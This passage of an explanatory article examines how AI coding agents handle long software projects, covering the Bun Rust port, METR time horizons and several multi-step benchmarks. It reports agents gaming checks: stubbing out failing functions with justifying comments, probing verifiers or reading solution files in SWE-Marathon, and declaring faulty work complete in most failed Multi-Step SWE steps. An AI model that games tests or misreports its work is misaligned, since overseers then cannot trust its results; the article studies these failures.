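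Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used. But some outside evidence suggests that the new version works. Anthropic has shipped it inside Claude Code since June, and Willison found traces of it in his own copy of Claude Code before its release.

A rewrite avoids much of what makes a new project hard. If an agent doesn't know what a function should do with an empty file, it can read the old function or run it, so nobody has to write a specification. Sumner also asked for a close translation that kept the old structure, which left the agents few design decisions. The team had already written Bun's tests in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both versions. On Linux, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. The agents could work through a list of compiler errors, about 16,000 at one point, and then through the failing tests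 until none were left.

Sumner still made the main decisions. He chose to translate everything at once, spent about three hours with the model working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and tested the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Two other copies of the model reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing a folder ran commands that disrupted one another's work. Later, when they had to make the code compile, some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

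The tests didn't catch everything, and the team has since fixed 19 faults that the rewrite introduced. One came from a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust, an assertion (a check that something is true) with an instruction inside it. Zig ran the instruction in every build, but Rust dropped the whole assertion, including the instruction, from the released version. In another case, an agent set a size to 64 as a placeholder for 2,048 and left a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value. That never happened, and large projects hit the lower limit.

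The Bun port is the kind of demonstration Newman found missing in 2023. It was much larger than his week-long project, although an experienced engineer watched it throughout.

Daniel Stenberg complains that the Rust rewrites of curl lack some 200 bug fixes that the original has gained since. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains how the same problem delays rewrites done by hand. A team expects to need nine months, but by then the original has new features that the team must also copy, and the work can take more than two years.

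Bun's port took 11 days, which left little time for the two versions to diverge. The team then made the Rust version the main one, so it had no older version to keep up with. People who rewrite curl from outside the project can't make their version the main one. They would have to copy nearly 100 changes a week for as long as the original remains in use, and check each one against code with a different structure.

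### METR's time horizon

A few successful rewrites don't show how often agents succeed at long tasks in general. The best-known measure of that is METR's time horizon, on which Newman based his forecasts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, calculated it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, running models on the same ones and assuming that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

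P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. With a horizon of 12 hours and *b* = 1, a model would complete 80% of three-hour tasks but only 23% of 40-hour tasks. This model would need a 50% horizon of 160 hours to meet Newman's standard of 80% success on tasks that fill a working week. These are hours of human work, and the model may finish much sooner.

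Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the test were long enough to challenge the model. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress.

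In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements with tasks they estimated would take people far longer. Newsroom America reports that the original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, and that the update found some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR warns in the update's title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Statisticians and other readers have questioned what time horizons mean. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for models than tasks that took two minutes. A model could therefore raise its horizon from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, even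 though both are tenfold increases.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer, examined the figures for how long tasks take people, which METR had treated as exact. Some figures came from only a few people, and others were estimates for tasks that no person had completed. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of four months, that would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time.

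So the trend is more reliable than any single horizon, but neither is strong evidence of how well agents do work that has no automatic check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Agents that build on their own code

Most benchmarks grade an agent once, at the end of a single task. *Multi-Step SWE*, by Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) of the company Klavis AI, tests agents on a series of requests. Its benchmark has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each, for a total of 574 steps. Each step is a full engineering request with a limit of two to four hours, and the agent starts from the code it left after the previous step.

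In one task, the agent writes a Java program that runs code written in Lua 5.1, then upgrades it one Lua version at a time to 5.5. Lua 5.3 introduced a separate type for whole numbers, which changes the results of some arithmetic. The agent has to change that behaviour and keep everything else working.

A hidden verifier grades each step, usually with tests that specialists in the field already use. Most verifiers also retest behaviour from earlier steps. An attempt solves a task only if it passes every step in full. Nine models attempted each task four times.

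| Model | Steps passed | Attempts that solved the task | Tasks solved in at least one of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 21.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 6.5% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 24.4% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
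| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 22.1% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. The top two models' scores are too close to rank them, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 11.6% to 25.7%. The models also ran in different harnesses, so the scores reflect the harnesses as well as the models.

Agents did best at making an existing library faster without changing its output. Across all models, 15.0% of attempts at these optimisation tasks succeeded, and Fable 5.1 succeeded in 45.8% of its attempts. This work involves some exploration, but the agent can time the code after each change and see immediately whether it helped. Moving old applications to newer frameworks came next, at 13.9%, followed by adding features from later releases, at 5.1%.

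Version upgrades like the Lua task were the hardest, at 2.9%. They require an agent to revise its own earlier design repeatedly, so poor early choices should do the most damage there. But they also begin with a very large first step. In one such task, the first version is a program that runs PHP 5.6, and its reference solution has about 37,000 lines of C. An agent that gets part of this wrong fails the task before any requirement changes.

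### Why failures cluster

The median task has eight steps. If Opus 5.5 had passed each of them independently 56.8% of the time, it would have completed all eight in

0.568⁸ ≈ 1.1%

of attempts. It actually solved 18.5%, about 17 times as many. Its failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain attempts, leaving others with none.

One possible reason is that a failure makes later steps more likely to fail. If an agent never repairs a fault in its Lua program, the verifier may find the same fault at every later step. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and only 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

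The other possibility is that some tasks suit some models better than others. Suppose half of all pairings of a model and a task have an 80% chance of success at every step, regardless of earlier results, and the other half have a 10% chance. Agents would then pass 72% of steps after a success and 23% after a failure. These rates are fairly close to the real figures, so the real pattern could arise even if no step affects the next.

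Both effects probably contribute, but the results don't show how much each one matters. To find out, researchers would have to start agents at each step from a correct version of the earlier code, which Zeng and colleagues leave for future work. Agents' success rate did decline over the course of a task, from 40.7% of steps in the first fifth to 27.8% in the last fifth.

### How failed steps ended

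Few agents ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and for six of the nine models, the typical failed step ended with more than an hour left. Successful and failed sessions at the same step took about the same amount of time.

Zeng and colleagues examined a sample of 2,157 final reports to see why agents had stopped. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcomings. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. It cited the time limit as the reason in only 3%. The remaining 19% ended without a report.

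The verifier rejected 57% of the steps that agents reported as completely successful, compared with 65% of all steps. Opus 5.5's reports were more informative. It failed 43% of steps overall, but 26% of those it described as complete without reservation.

The agents had usually tested their work, but against their own understanding of the request. If an agent misreads a specification and then writes tests from the same misreading, the tests will pass. Public tests missed errors too. In a web page layout task, Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only two public tests covered such layouts, compared with 22 hidden ones.

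Agents that passed the same steps had typically compared their work with something independent. In one migration task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. Another agent made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed it.

In many other failures, the agent had seen evidence of the fault and explained it away. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that its program returned an invalid number where the documentation specified zero. It accepted this because the inherited code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. In another task, Fable 5.1's own type checker flagged 11 methods, and the model decided they were acceptable. The agents that Clark and colleagues tested on live services similarly explained away evidence that contradicted their first diagnosis.

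### Projects of 40 to 400 hours

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 whole projects, most of which have no intermediate grades. The projects include writing a C compiler, building a copy of the workplace chat service Slack, and translating Kubernetes, a large system for running programs on many computers. They estimated that each project would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The agents had two to ten hours, depending on the project.

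In June 2026, none of the 13 combinations of model and harness succeeded in more than 30% of attempts, far below Newman's 80%. The smallest of these projects would take a working week. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which their developers have since replaced, so the scores are dated.

Agents also tried to cheat. In 13.8% of the 1,300 attempts, an agent took at least one step towards getting round the task or the verifier, for example by probing the verifier or reading a file with the solution. In 10.2%, the final work included a clear attempt to bypass the checks. The verifiers rejected all 132 of these, but Desai and colleagues note that they could count only cheating that left traces. The rate varied by model, from 26% of attempts with GPT-5.5 to 0.5% with Opus 4.7.

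Zeng and colleagues attacked their own verifiers during development and found that a program could appear 194 times faster by saving and reusing its earlier answers. Ordinary projects' tests rarely guard against this, which matters for anyone who relies on tests to supervise long projects.

The researchers used GPT-5.5 to sort 526 failures from ten of the projects. In 41.6% the agent submitted code that didn't work, in 31.4% it ran out of time, and in 15.4% it cheated. Stopping too early was the main problem in only 7.6%, a far smaller share than in *Multi-Step SWE*. The tighter limits probably explain part of the difference. Ten hours is short for a project that would take a person several hundred hours, and Desai and colleagues didn't tell agents how long they had.

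Some agents also got stuck. One made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In the Terminus 2 harness, 32% of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call from the same attempt, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Within each task, the attempts that used the most tokens were slightly less successful than those that used the fewest.

### Whether length is itself a difficulty

When METR (2025) introduced the time horizon, it observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. Agents do fail more often on long tasks, but this could have several causes.

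*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates three possible reasons why agents fail more often on long tasks. Small errors accumulate even if every step is equally easy. Long tasks may also contain harder steps. Or the earlier work may make the later work harder, for example by filling the context window with distracting text or leaving faults in the code. The length of the task itself makes steps harder only in the third case.

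They propose a way to tell whether something beyond accumulated error is happening. Researchers let the agent attempt each stage separately from a correct starting point, multiply the success rates to get an expected rate for the whole task, and compare this with what the agent achieves from start to finish:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

If an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time, we would expect it to complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it completes all four only 10% of the time, Γ is about 1.4, and something about doing the repairs in one long run has made them harder than they are separately. A Γ near zero would mean that accumulated error explains the whole decline.

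The 1.1% calculated above for *Multi-Step SWE* can't be used as this expected rate, because it is based on an average over very different tasks and the agents started each step from their own code instead of a correct version. The agents did better than 1.1%, but that doesn't mean long projects are easier than they look.

Peng and colleagues' ChainSWE test, which has 100 chains of bugs from 54 software projects, is the closest to a proper comparison. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from correct code, and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. The bugs were the same in both conditions, so harder bugs can't explain the gap. Agents failed to fix 663 later bugs when working on their own code, but fixed 318 of those same bugs when starting from correct code. Chance may explain some of those 318 failures, since an agent doesn't fix the same bug every time, but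 the overall difference of 22 points is strong evidence that agents' own changes make later bugs harder for them to fix.

Another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, shows a larger drop that is harder to interpret. Agents scored about 80% or more on separate milestones in a project's history, but at best 38% when they worked through the milestones continuously. If a typical milestone depended on three earlier ones, accumulated error alone could lower an 80% score to 41%.

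*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Sinha and colleagues, approaches the question with a simpler task and gives reasons for both optimism and concern. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and can't recover from an error, the number of steps at which its success rate falls to one half is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any error fails the task, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. This improvement of less than one percentage point would barely show on a short test, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Part of the rapid growth in time horizons could come from this effect, without any new ability to manage long projects.

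The concern comes from an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, which Peng and colleagues summarise. Sinha and colleagues had models keep track of a changing value over many turns, and edited the history to vary how many of the earlier answers were wrong. At the same turn, models were more accurate when the history contained fewer errors. The history was equally long in each case, so its contents must have made the difference. Peng and colleagues note that the artificial task doesn't show how large the effect is in real agents, which can also run tests and correct themselves.

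It is unclear whether agents would do better if they cleared old text from the context window more often. Desai and colleagues found that none of the 71 attempts that used one harness's summariser succeeded, compared with 8.9% of those without it. If the true success rate were 8.9% in both groups, all 71 would fail by chance about once in 700 times. But a harness summarises only when an attempt has become very long, and attempts tend to run long when the agent is already struggling, so the summaries may not have caused the failures.

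### Memory, exploration, judgement or plain error

Some of these failures fit one of Newman's missing abilities well. Others could have several causes, and the recorded behaviour doesn't reveal which.

| What happened | Most likely cause | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Rust dropped an instruction inside an assertion | Plain error about the two languages | None likely |
| An agent left a temporary size of 64 in Bun | Memory, because later agents didn't act on the comment | Plain oversight by the reviewers |
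| An agent called one tool 877 times in a row | Exploration, because it didn't change its approach | A fault in the harness; lost track of earlier calls |
| An agent explained away an invalid number | Judgement about the evidence | Plain error about what the documentation required |
| An agent upgraded a library without a request | Judgement about the scope of the job | Misread instructions |
| An agent stopped with checks still failing | Judgement about when to stop | No further ideas to try; a habit from training on shorter tasks |

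The temporary size shows that writing a fact down doesn't ensure it will be recalled when needed. The comment recorded exactly what remained to be done, but nobody had a reason to reopen the file. An engineer who had written the comment might have remembered it when the next phase began. Searching for such comments before the release would have worked just as well, so this example is a weak argument for changing the model.

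In 78% of the failed steps in *Multi-Step SWE*, the agent showed poor judgement of its own work, either by calling faulty work complete or by stopping with known faults and time to spare. But this describes how the steps ended, and the underlying fault may have been a simple slip that any programmer could make. An agent with better judgement would then have found the slip but might not have been able to repair it. Similarly, Desai and colleagues saw signs of inadequate checking in 524 of their 526 failures, which is too common to explain why attempts failed in different ways.

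Early stopping is the hardest failure to classify. An agent that lists three failing tests and ends its session with an hour left may have decided that the work was good enough, which would be poor judgement, or run out of ideas, which would be poor exploration. A harness that made the agent continue could help to distinguish the two, because the agent should make progress if it has untried ideas and repeat itself if it doesn't. The cause is also unclear when Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments of an email command, contrary to the specification in its own folder. The relevant page might have dropped out of its context window, or the model might have relied on its own test instead of a page it could still see.

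ChainSWE leaves a similar question open: why do agents do worse on code they have changed themselves than on correct code? There are at least two possible reasons. Their earlier changes may have left faults in the code, which would suggest they simply made mistakes. They may also have departed from the maintainers' design in ways that make further changes harder, which would suggest poor judgement or the lack of what Naur called a theory of the program. Better memory may not help much in either case. When Wang and colleagues gave agents a correct list of requirements for an inherited project, most still failed to make the requested change.

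Exploration is the least tested of the four. Nearly all these projects come with a specification, an existing program or a target speed, so an agent seldom has to work out what kind of design could succeed. The optimisation tasks come closest to requiring this, and agents did best on those. Their high scores fit the other evidence that agents can search well when they have a fast and accurate measure of progress. But these scores are weak evidence of how agents would do on a project like Google's document index, where the team first had to discover what to measure.
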